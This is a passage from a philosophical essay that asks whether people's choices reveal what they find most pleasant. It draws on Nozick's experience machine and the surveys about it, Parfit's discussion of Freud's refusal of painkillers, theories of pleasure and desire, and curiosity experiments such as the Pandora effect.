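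"Knowledge" also covers whatever else the pill leaves out. A scientist may refuse because her work could cure a disease, because she wants to work out the answer herself, or, as Mill might say, from a sense of dignity.

### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had already asked the general question in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences for the next two years from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. In the tank, she believes that it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether we would plug in for life, and what could matter to us other than how our lives feel from the inside.

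Nozick expects us to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and suggests three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. Third, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

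Nozick imagines further machines that supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would make us whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. He thinks we would still object that these machines were living our lives for us. Like the pill in the case of Ruth and Karim, each new machine supplies one more of the things that usually come together and leaves out the rest.

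When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he had the user choose once, for life, and then forget having chosen. He also described a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work, whose wife is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him, though he never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our children, however pleasant it felt. The man wants his family to love him, and his enjoyment depends on believing that they do.

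A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that a pill like Stock's could work, because "your mental tongue would probe for your accomplishment and find nothing". The machine also avoids this difficulty, because it supplies the belief in the accomplishment along with the joy.

### What people say they would choose

Researchers have since put Nozick's offer and several variants to survey participants. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a short version of the machine with an "experience pill". The pill changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, so it is the closest of these offers to Stock's.

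Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he told undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students.

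Other surveys asked what would be best for the person choosing. In Weijers's main variant, that person is a stranger named Boris. He has spent half of his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked Americans recruited online whether they themselves should accept a permanent place, with and without being told that all their friends and family had taken places in their own machines. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show how 1,642 philosophers answered when a 2020 survey asked whether they would enter.

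| Study | Offer | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | 53% |
| PhilPapers | Experience machine (philosophers) | 13.34% (76.86% would not enter; 9.81% gave another answer) |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life in prison | 87% |
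| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure | 10% |
| Weijers | Machine for oneself | 42% of 140 people |
| Weijers | The same, with friends and family in their own machines | 68% of 101 people |

These are answers to a questionnaire about a hypothetical machine, so they are evidence about choice only if people can predict what they would do. The curiosity experiments described in a later section use real choices with smaller stakes.

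### Doubts about the offer

Refusing the pill counts against the view that people seek nothing but pleasure only if the person refusing believes the pill will work. Suppose Ruth thinks it has a one-in-five chance of doing nothing. Its expected pleasure is then 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, less than the 7 she gets from research, so she refuses it for the sake of pleasure.

Many participants seem to have had such doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 per cent of the people who refused the machine in Weijers's study rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He classed another 10 per cent as having imagined things that were not in the story, because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia points out that this is unfair to some of them, since Nozick himself gives the machine's artificiality as a reason to refuse.

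Doubts of this kind do not account for most of the refusals. Sixty-six of Weijers's 79 students refused. If we exclude both groups of answers, about 37 refusers remain, compared with 13 students who would plug in. This count relies on the students' stated reasons, though, and Weijers warns that the reason someone writes down may not be what motivated her.

Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. Guido Löhr gave several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, he found that 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople failed to imagine the case as described. This is a reason not to give the PhilPapers figure extra weight just because it comes from experts.

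Acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill. The result fits two explanations. A hedonist can say that people are used to pills and trust them more. But a pill that does not change what someone perceives also takes away less of what Nozick thought we wanted. She would still see her real friends and do her real work, and would only feel better about them than the facts warranted.

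### Keeping the life one has

People often prefer to leave things as they are, even without a good reason. Psychologists call this status quo bias, and Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that it best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. If Ruth gives a bonus of more than 1 to whatever she is already doing, she will continue her research and refuse the pill, even though she cares only about pleasure and knows that the pill would give her more.

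De Brigard reversed the question to expose this bias, asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the finding that 13 per cent chose reality. That figure comes from the version in which real life meant prison, and a person who valued reality highly might still want to stay out of prison. When students knew nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent (13 of 24) chose to leave.

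The Monaco version is more puzzling. A rich artist's life is presumably pleasant, and it is real, so pleasure and truth are both reasons to leave the machine. Yet half of the students chose to stay. This is a problem for Nozick and equally for anyone who thinks that people choose whatever they expect to be most pleasant. De Brigard's explanation is that people value the life they have, whether or not it is virtual. De Brigard (2025) defends this explanation again in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another influence on the answers, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

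Rowland objects that De Brigard has reversed the bias rather than removed it, since the machine is now the status quo. A student who stays in it may be as biased as one who refuses to enter.

Attachment to one's present life may also not be a bias, since leaving that life means leaving people. Weijers tested this in 2018 by telling some participants that their friends and family had all gone into machines and would be out of reach whatever they decided. Acceptance was 26 percentage points higher than among participants who weren't told this. In both versions the machine offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with enhanced copies of the same friends, so anyone who trusted it and wanted only pleasure would have accepted either way. Some of those who refused when their friends were still within reach probably wanted to stay with them. Weijers concludes that losing existing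 relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the share of people who accept an offer does not measure how much any of them values what they would give up.

### Boris and the price of reality

Weijers designed the Boris case so that neither option would be the status quo. Participants also chose for someone else, which should make them more detached. According to his later summary, choosing for a stranger and neutralising the status quo each raised acceptance of the machine by 12 percentage points, and removing other distractions raised it by 16. A small majority then favoured the machine. Weijers concluded only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences make a life go well.

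Rowland thinks the answers are compatible with most people valuing reality for its own sake. Someone can think reality is good for Boris but a great deal of extra pleasure is even better for him. Leila weighs things this way when she takes the pill although she cares about knowledge. Rowland finds some support in De Brigard's figures, because far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, as we would expect if they were weighing reality against pleasure. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt more depressed in the past week were also more likely to accept the machine, though he warns that he had not yet corrected for the number of factors he tested.

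Rowland therefore made the pleasures equal. In the terms of the example, Weijers's version tests whether *wk* is larger than the pleasure Boris would give up by choosing reality, while Rowland's tests only whether *w* is above zero. Seventy-three of Rowland's 81 participants said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations that suggested they had made a slip or believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

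The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. First, participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Second, choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who was 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters would have reason to choose it in case she was wrong. Rowland had anticipated the first objection and asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself, which is also evidence against the second objection. But their answers do not show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, and in Weijers's version, Boris might have had to give up a lot.

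### Wanting the truth and benefiting from it

A hedonist can accept that people want truth but deny that it is good for them. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) argues that people do not necessarily want what contributes most to their well-being. Getting what they want can make them miserable. It can also have no effect on anyone's well-being, as with some wishes about what happens after one's death.

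This is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from "most people want to live in reality" to "living in reality is good for people". Most people also want to be rich, but it does not follow that someone who doesn't want to be rich is mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nozick's supporters should argue instead that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it. The surveys then matter because they offer competing explanations, such as distrust and status quo bias. Nozick says that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

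Ruth's friend does not need to settle this dispute, because his inference depends on what she desires rather than what is good for her. The reply defends hedonism by giving up psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

Some answers that the researchers set aside are also evidence against psychological hedonism. Participants told Weijers that they had responsibilities to others, and one of Löhr's philosophers wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". These answers are a distraction in a study of well-being, which asks what would be best for the person choosing. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar complaint about comparisons between a real life and an identical simulated one. They think people favour the real life partly because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better. But a man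 who stays out of the machine for his son's sake has a reason other than his own pleasure, unless he cares about his son only for the pleasure it gives him.

### Distress at the thought of the machine

Matthew Silverstein has defended the hedonist explanation of the refusals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the desire for pleasure is central to human motivation and shapes all our other desires, so even the wish to stay out of the machine comes from a concern for pleasure. The encyclopedia objects that most people appear to choose the less pleasant option, and that a psychological hedonist has to explain this by positing an unconscious desire for pleasure for which there is no independent evidence.

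A more modest version is plausible, according to the encyclopedia. The thought of the tank is unpleasant, and people may refuse just to be rid of that thought. Nozick tells his readers to ignore a few moments of distress, but people put off going to the dentist to avoid such moments, and some never visit another continent because they are afraid of flying.

This probably explains some refusals, but we still cannot infer from a choice which option would be more enjoyable. If Ruth turns down years of greater pleasure because she hates the minute she spends thinking about the pill, her choice reflects how pleasant she finds the *idea* of each option, which may be as poor a guide to the experience as it was for the man in the tent.

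Silverstein's larger claim is about where desires come from, and a desire can come from pleasure without being a desire for pleasure. A girl may start reading because her father gives her a sweet for every chapter. Ten years later she reads because she wants to know how the novel ends, and she would not put it down for a bag of sweets.

A tank full of electrodes might disturb anyone, but a pill is an ordinary object. If a scientist is distressed by the thought of taking one pill and never making another discovery, the most likely reason is that she wants to make discoveries. In that case, her distress depends on her desire for discovery, so it cannot replace that desire as an explanation of her refusal.

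### Butler on hunger and its pleasures

Bishop Butler argued that people desire things other than pleasure. Eating pleases a hungry man because he wants food. If he wanted only pleasure, getting food would satisfy no desire, and he would lose that source of pleasure. So the pleasure of getting what we want depends on wanting something other than pleasure. Nozick makes a related point, that we want the experience of doing some things only because we first want to do them.

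The joy of discovery seems to depend on wanting to know. A mathematician who solves a problem after a year of work is overjoyed, while a passer-by who sees the solution on a blackboard feels nothing, because only the mathematician wanted to know the answer. Stock's pill would copy a joy that scientists ordinarily feel because they care about something other than joy.

Butler's argument does not cover every pleasure, since a warm bath or the smell of bread can please someone who was not wanting anything. A hedonist can reply that Ruth's first solved puzzle may have pleased her in the same way, and that she then came to want answers as a means to more of that pleasure. On this account, satisfying her desire for answers pleases her, but she wants them only for the pleasure. Although Butler has shown that the desire comes before the pleasure of satisfying it, that desire could still depend on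 a general desire for pleasure.

The pill helps to decide between these accounts. If someone wants a thing only as a means, she should stop wanting it when she is offered a better means to the same end. A woman who takes the bus only to get to work will gladly accept a lift from a neighbour. If Ruth wants answers only for the pleasure they bring, she should gladly take the pill instead, provided that she trusts it and isn't clinging to her habits. If she still wants the answer, she probably didn't want it only as a means.

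### Whether pleasure is the only reason

Yudkowsky adds a point that he credits to a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. To reduce everything we value to happiness, one must show that happiness is the only consideration in all our decisions, not just the most important one. People can want a thing both for itself and as a means to something else. Yudkowsky gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values the pain relief, but he may have taken the pill mainly so that he could finish the post.

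This sets a demanding standard for psychological hedonism. Many people observe that scientists enjoy their work and often give up when it stops being fun. We would expect both whether scientists cared only about pleasure or also about knowledge. In the example, psychological hedonism is true of Ruth only if her *w* is exactly 0. If it were 0.1, she would choose the more pleasant evening nearly every time, but psychological hedonism would still be false of her.

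Critics of psychological hedonism have an easier task, since a single person who knowingly gives up pleasure for something else refutes a claim about everyone. They do have to show that she believed the offer and was not just keeping to what she knew, and the surveys do not establish this for any particular participant. But if psychological hedonism is true, every refusal comes from some error, bias or hidden pursuit of pleasure, even when people say they accept the story and care about what is real. That is hard to believe, and I know of no survey result that requires us to believe it.

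If *w* is small, even if it is not exactly 0, Ruth's friend will seldom be far wrong in supposing that she enjoyed what she chose more than the alternative. If she chooses research over a film, then *h* for the research is at least *h* for the film minus *w* times the difference in knowledge. If *w* is 0.1 and the research gives her 5 more units of knowledge than the film, the research can be at most half a unit less pleasant. If *w* is 1, as it is for Karim, it can be up to 5 units less pleasant.

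## Freud's refusal of painkillers and the definition of pleasure

A hedonist can also account for Karim's preference by defining pleasure in terms of preference. If the more pleasant of two experiences is by definition the one a person prefers, Karim cannot prefer an evening of mathematics and also find it less pleasant than a film. Ruth's friend would then seem to have been right.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) applies a definition of this kind to an extreme case. He writes that Sigmund Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life, "preferring to think in torment than to be confusedly euphoric". Parfit credits the example to the philosopher James Griffin.

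### What Freud refused

Freud lived with cancer of the mouth for sixteen years. His friend and biographer Ernest Jones (1957) says in *The Life and Work of Sigmund Freud* that Freud disliked taking drugs and once told the writer Stefan Zweig that he would rather "think in torment" than be unable to think clearly. Zweig uses nearly the same words in his memoir (put online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2018), but as his own description of Freud, who would "rather think under torture than not think at all". Jones may have turned Zweig's sentence into a quotation, or Freud may have said it and Zweig used it in his description.

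The evidence for the refusal itself is stronger. Time's *Freud and Death*, an article on a book by Freud's doctor Max Schur, reports that Freud opposed drugs that might cloud his mind. The Nation's obituary, *Sigmund Freud*, says he took only an occasional aspirin until his last hours, when he had morphine. Several of these accounts come from his admirers, and they are not reliable on every detail. Lacoursiere (2008) argues in *Freud's Death* that Jones and Schur contradict each other about the time of death, and that a friend of Freud's daughter Anna gave the last injection in Schur's absence.

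Freud did accept some pain relief. Besides the aspirin, Jones mentions orthoform, a local anaesthetic that Anna applied several times a night. Freud also accepted morphine in the end. On 21 September 1939 he reminded Schur of a promise to help him when he could no longer carry on, and said that it was now only torture and no longer made sense. Schur gave him morphine, and he died two days later. Zweig says Freud agreed to this only once he saw he would not be able to go on writing. These choices suggest that he wanted less pain, but wanted even more to think clearly for as long as he could.

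Neither Jones nor Zweig mentions euphoria when describing Freud's refusal of painkillers, so he may have expected the drugs to leave him foggy rather than euphoric. If so, his real choice was less stark than in Parfit's version. But he still refused drugs that would have made him feel better, even if only by dulling the pain.

### Opposite verdicts on Freud

Parfit describes two kinds of hedonist. Narrow hedonists think pleasure and pain are distinctive kinds of experience, like the smell of lilac or the feeling of nausea. On their view, Freud chose the worse state, because he turned down euphoria, which contains a great deal of pleasure, for torment, which contains a great deal of pain. Preference-hedonists think a pleasure is an experience we want while we are having it, and that the more we want it, the greater the pleasure. On their view, thinking in torment was the better state for Freud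 because he preferred it.

Parfit first says that, for a preference-hedonist, the experience a person prefers is the more pleasant one. When he discusses Freud, however, he grants that euphoria is more pleasant than torment, and he advises preference-hedonists not to call Freud's torment more pleasant just because Freud preferred it. They should claim only that Freud's life went better if it went as he preferred. This advice is sensible, but Ruth's friend had hoped to use the definition to learn how her evening felt. If he follows Parfit's advice, he can conclude only that she had the evening that was better for her.

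The verdict also depends on when Freud has the preference. While he was in pain and thinking clearly, he preferred to stay that way. If he had taken the drug, he might have been content to remain euphoric. Parfit says elsewhere in the appendix that we should count the preferences a person would have had in each alternative as well as his actual ones. A preference-hedonist who followed this rule would agree with the narrow hedonist if Freud would have preferred staying euphoric more strongly than he actually preferred staying lucid.

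Parfit would avoid this problem by counting only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. He defends this restriction with an imaginary drug that gives an addict a very strong desire each morning for another injection. She always has a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant, and the desire becomes painful only if she waits more than an hour. If we added up all her satisfied desires, addiction would count as having improved her life. Parfit rejects this because, considering her life as a whole, she would rather not be an addict. In the same way, Freud's settled view of how to spend his last months could override whatever he would have wanted while drugged. That is plausible as an account of what was good for him, but we learn even less from it about how any particular hour felt.

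### Why pleasure might depend on wanting

The strongest reason for tying pleasure to preference is that pleasures are so varied. Parfit compares quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, working out an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no distinctive quality that they all share. He thinks their common feature is instead that we want them while we are having them.

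The same sensation can also please a person at one time and not at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* notes that how good food tastes depends on how well nourished we are, and that a touch can delight or distress us depending on who is touching us. Parfit mentions drugs whose users report that a pain feels the same but that they no longer dislike it. We would call these drugs effective painkillers, which suggests that the bad part of pain is our dislike of it. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, considers the objection that stepping barefoot on a tack seems to hurt in itself. He suggests that this may be an illusion, in which we project our intense dislike onto a neutral sensation.

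Some philosophers still think that pleasure depends on how an experience feels. G. E. Moore assumed that there is one distinctive feeling of pleasure, and Ben Bramble has recently defended that view. C. D. Broad and Shelly Kagan instead favoured the view that pleasantness is a "hedonic tone" that belongs to other experiences, much as loudness belongs to sounds. Thunder and a violin sound nothing alike, but both can be loud, and one can be louder than the other. If pleasantness is like loudness, a good meal and a good tragedy can both feel pleasant without sharing an extra sensation. The hedonic tone account can also explain why bread tastes better to a hungry man, since the tone of the experience can change while the flavour stays the same.

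The argument from variety therefore counts more against a single feeling of pleasure than against hedonic tone. It also relies on introspection, which has a poor record on this question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries trained people to report the basic elements of their experience, hoping to learn whether pleasure was a sensation, a separate kind of element or a tone of other elements. The reports varied too much with each laboratory's training to settle the matter. Parfit's failure to find a common quality is weak evidence that there isn't one, though people who say they can find it are relying on introspection too.

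### Sidgwick's restriction

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick could not find a constant quality in his pleasures either. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends at the time as desirable or, in comparisons, as preferable. She must be considering it "merely as feeling", leaving aside the conditions that produce it, its consequences, and anything else about it that other people could judge as well as she can.

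Suppose a father would rather spend an evening at his daughter's school play than at a professional production. Part of what he prefers is being there for her, but Sidgwick would have him set that aside and compare the evenings only by how they feel. He may still prefer the school play, because feeling proud of her is pleasant.

Sidgwick used the restriction against Mill. He argued that when people prefer a supposedly higher pleasure that is less pleasant, they prefer something about the circumstances in which it arises, not the feeling itself. The same explanation is natural in Karim's case.

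On Sidgwick's definition, we cannot tell from Freud's refusal alone which state was more pleasant. If Freud valued understanding for itself, or wanted to finish a manuscript, he did not choose merely on the basis of how each state felt. If he had, he would presumably have preferred euphoria. Sidgwick's definition therefore fits the ordinary meaning of "pleasant" better than Parfit's first formulation, but an observer who uses it must find out the reasons for a person's preferences.

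### Bossaball and the direction of explanation

Sidgwick's definition involves a judgement that a feeling is desirable. Heathwood instead defines being pleased that something is so as wanting it to be so while believing that it is. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, the philosopher Declan Smithies tests this proposal with variations on one of Heathwood's examples. Annika once saw a sport called bossaball on television in a bar and loved it. After years of searching, she finds it on in another bar, but it bores her, the kind of disappointment Sidgwick compared to "Dead Sea" apples, which turn to ashes in the mouth. Annika wants to watch bossaball and knows that she is watching it, so Heathwood's account seems to imply that she is pleased.

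Heathwood replies that the objection ignores timing. When the game starts, Annika wants to watch it and is pleased to be watching. Later she is no longer pleased, but she no longer wants to watch either. She never has what she wants without being pleased.

Smithies therefore imagines Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it. She feels nothing as she watches a game at a bar, but she asks the bartender not to change the channel because she hopes she will start to enjoy it. She wants to keep watching while she watches, and she knows she is getting what she wants, yet she feels no pleasure. Heathwood has suggested that only "affective" desires count. Smithies answers that Barbara's desire is affective, since it would normally make her feel pleased and only her depression prevents it. If Heathwood counted only desires that actually produce pleasure, his account would risk becoming trivial.

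Barbara is a good counterexample to the account of being pleased *that* something is so, but a weaker one to the view that a pleasant sensation is one we want for how it feels. She does not want her present numbness. She wants to stay because she might feel something better later, so a philosopher who combined Heathwood's account with Sidgwick's restriction could agree that she is getting no pleasure. Ruth's friend would still be misled if he saw her ask the bartender to leave the game on, because people who are enjoying a game do the same. A later section describes experimental evidence of wanting without liking.

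Smithies instead proposes to explain desire in terms of pleasure. On his theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. He refers to imagining rather than believing because of a third viewer, Charlotte, who wants to see bossaball again only while she is unsure whether she ever will. She loses interest once she learns the answer either way. Imagining that she will see it pleases her, but believing it would not. Helena, in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, likewise takes pleasure in imagining that Demetrius loves her, though she is miserable because he doesn't.

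On this theory, every desire has some connection with pleasure, but the pleasure is that of imagining an option. The theory therefore supports Ruth's friend less than it may seem to, since the man in the tent is just as miserable. It can explain Freud's refusal by saying that he liked the thought of working with a clear head, or hated the thought of confusion, and either could be true of a man in terrible pain. Smithies also holds that a person can be motivated to do something without desiring it, so on his theory a choice does not guarantee even that the person enjoyed imagining what they chose.

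### From the choice to the feeling

Even if pleasure consists in wanting a feeling while one has it, Ruth's choice reflects what she preferred beforehand. Her friend needs to know which feeling Ruth would want more while having it, and the definition does not make these two preferences agree.

They would agree if Ruth wanted each option only for how it would feel, if her preference between the feelings would last through the experiences, and if she knew from experience what both were like. A man who turns a shower tap back and forth between two temperatures and leaves it at one comes close to meeting all these conditions. He is comparing sensations he has just had, is still under the water, and probably has no other reason to favour either temperature. His choice is therefore good evidence of which temperature is more pleasant.

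Ruth's choice of mathematics over a film may meet none of these conditions, since she may want the answer, change her mind once she starts, or never have seen the film. Freud kept refusing painkillers while he was in pain, so he knew first-hand what it was like to think in torment. But Jones describes him as a complete stranger to opiates, which suggests he was comparing a state he knew with one he could only imagine. Trying the drug might not have helped much, because confusion would have made it hard for him to compare the two.

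Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of their choice does not solve the problem. Parfit imagines that he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he would not have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret showed that he had the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit suggests comparing how strongly he would have preferred each evening while having it. If he would be very glad to be reading *King Lear* but only mildly glad to be at the party, reading gives him the better evening. An observer who sees him happily reading does not know how glad he would have been at the party.

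Heathwood describes an offer that makes the two kinds of preference conflict. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you permanently to a new city, with new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. He will also give you a drug that gradually makes you want all of them and stop missing your old life. You might refuse in horror, even though after a year you would have been more satisfied with the new life than you are with the old one. Your refusal would accurately show what you want now, but it would be a poor guide to which life you would want more while living it.

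### Thinking clearly and seeming to think clearly

Freud may have wanted the experience of thinking clearly, or he may have wanted to think clearly in fact. Parfit's example of deception helps to separate these desires. Suppose someone strongly wants other people not to deceive him. For a preference-hedonist, it matters only that he believes they aren't deceiving him, because a false belief would feel the same as a true one. What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about his own life, including those about facts he cannot detect, so on that theory it is worse for him if the belief is false.

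A drug that worked like Nozick's experience machine could have removed Freud's pain and made it seem to him that he was writing lucid pages when he was writing nonsense. Wanting to actually think clearly would have given him a reason to refuse the drug, but wanting only the experience of thinking clearly would not.

Nobody offered Freud such a drug, but there is some evidence of how he would have responded. According to Jones, he continued to treat patients until the end of July 1939, less than two months before he died. An analyst who only believed he understood his patients would have been of little use to them. That April, Freud complained in a letter to his friend Marie Bonaparte that the people around him were trying to convince him that the cancer was shrinking. He wrote that he did not believe them and did not like "being deceived".

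That letter concerns his prognosis, so it does not prove that he would have refused a comforting illusion about his own mind, but it does make it likely that he cared about more than the experience. If he refused painkillers only because he wanted to actually think clearly, his refusal resembles Karim's refusal of the pill and does not reveal a preference between two feelings. He may well have wanted both to think clearly and to have the experience of doing so. In that case, his refusal shows that the two together mattered more to him than relief from pain, but not how much the experience contributed.

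## Experiments in which people accept discomfort to find something out

Freud's refusal is one man's choice, and Stock's pill is not yet available. Psychologists have offered people similar choices with smaller stakes, in which they can learn something if they put up with some discomfort. The information is non-instrumental, which means that it cannot help the person get anything else. For example, someone who learns the result of a lottery an hour early can do nothing with it.

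In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed 40 people a series of coin flips, with a different sum of money on each side of the coin. Participants could learn each result at once by accepting low, moderate or high pain. Scimex's *When knowledge is pain* reports that people who refused the pain had the same chance of winning up to $10, but did not find out how much they had won. Participants often accepted even high pain.

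According to the press release, the "pain of not knowing" may sometimes be worse than physical pain. If so, the participants chose what felt better, and Ruth's friend could rely on his inference. But someone who wanted to know the result for its own sake would also have accepted the pain.

*Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* reports that people in similar experiments have given up a substantial part of their winnings, paid small sums and made physical efforts to learn results early. Their reasons probably vary. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) let people look at one of two lottery prizes that would be added together, although looking could not change the payment. Some people may look to be certain, and others because they hope to enjoy good news. To exclude the second motive, an experimenter needs information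 that nobody would look forward to.

### The Pandora effect

Hsee and Ruan (2016) argued in *The Pandora Effect* that curious people will act to resolve an uncertainty even if they expect the result to be unpleasant. The Association for Psychological Science describes their experiments in *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

In the first experiment, 54 students were waiting for what they thought was the real study. The researchers showed them ten pens, supposedly left over from another experiment, and said they could click the pens to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave an electric shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and heard that only some had batteries. Students with yellow pens clicked about five on average. Students who knew which pens gave a shock clicked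 about two red pens and one green one.

The students with yellow pens did not necessarily get many more shocks than the students who knew which pens were live. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* says that half of the pens were live, so five clicks would give two or three shocks on average, compared with two for the students who knew. Oddly, the students who knew clicked more red pens than green. They may have been bored, or curious about what a shock felt like, which they could not learn from a red sticker.

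A second experiment, with ten pens of each colour, had a similar result. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* reports that participants clicked 42 per cent of the uncertain pens and 14 per cent of the certain ones. These figures probably come from this experiment, since the averages in the first were about 50 and 30 per cent.

The third experiment also measured feelings. Students saw 48 buttons on a screen. Buttons marked "nails" played the sound of nails on a chalkboard, those marked "water" played running water, and those marked "?" were equally likely to play either. Students with mostly "?" buttons clicked about 39 of them, while students with mostly buttons marked "nails" or "water" clicked about 28. The students with mostly "?" buttons were less happy afterwards, and in general those who clicked more felt worse.

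We cannot conclude that these students would have been happier if they had left the buttons alone. Students with labelled buttons could listen to the water and avoid the nails, so they had a better chance of a pleasant session however curious they were. Mood at the end may also differ from pleasure during the session, since someone could enjoy the suspense before each sound and still finish in a bad mood.

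The fourth experiment, run online, comes closer to the right comparison. Participants could click on covered pictures to reveal centipedes, cockroaches and other insects. They clicked on more pictures, and felt worse overall, when they did not know what they would see. When they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier. This suggests that leaving pictures covered did not trouble them much, although thinking about their feelings may have affected their mood in other ways.

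### Later versions of the task

In *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults*, Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2023) adapted the insect task in four studies with 407 people. In the first two studies, participants could look at a covered picture of an animal or skip it. They saw the animal's name in the certain condition and a label such as "Something like (but not) a mosquito" in the uncertain condition. In the last two studies, they had to choose between two covered pictures. Both pictures had names in the certain condition and question marks in the uncertain condition. Colours and schematic faces showed whether each picture was negative, neutral or positive.

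| Study | Participants | Negative pictures viewed, animal named | Negative pictures viewed, animal uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 students | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | 48 students | 28% | 29% |
| 2 | 48 older adults | 34% | 47% |
| 3 (choice of two) | 48 students | 22% | 28% |
| 3 (choice of two) | 48 older adults | 17% | 24% |
| 4 (choice of two, online) | 180 adults aged 18 to 78 | 23% | 29% |

The effect was clear in the first study but absent in the second, in which students did almost the same task. It appeared again in the third and fourth studies but was small. In every version, people usually avoided the negative pictures, even when they did not know which animal they would see.

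Uncertainty did not significantly change how often people viewed neutral or positive pictures, and Yagi and colleagues conclude that it selectively increases exploration of negative information. In the first study, however, people viewed 87 per cent of the neutral pictures when they knew the animal, which left little room for an increase. In the last two studies, both pictures had question marks, so a participant who just wanted to resolve an uncertainty could choose either. Participants may also have chosen the negative one more often because a question mark puts people off less than the word "cockroach".

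Another set of experiments gives the Pandora effect less support. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people left to entertain themselves with their own thoughts could choose a mild shock, a strong one, one of random intensity, or none. The researchers found no clear preference for any type, although people drawn to uncertainty should favour the random shock. Most people tried all of them, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves when they had been able to try each intensity beforehand. Participants seem to have been curious about what the shocks felt like rather than which one they would get.

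### Risking a shock for a magic trick

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) offered people information they might seriously want, whereas pens and insects may attract people who have nothing better to do. Thirty-two volunteers, who had not eaten for at least two hours, watched 45 short videos of magic tricks and saw 45 pictures of food. They rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were about each trick or how much they would like to eat each food.

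After each rating, participants saw a wheel showing their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six, and chose whether to gamble. If they won, they got a token that might later earn them the food or the secret of the trick. If they lost, they got a token that might lengthen an electric shock at the end of the session. The researchers had set the shock at an uncomfortable but not painful level and let participants feel it beforehand. Participants wore electrodes throughout. Nobody received a shock at the end, but when the researchers asked participants in later versions of the experiment how much they had expected one, 89 per cent answered 3 or more out of 5.

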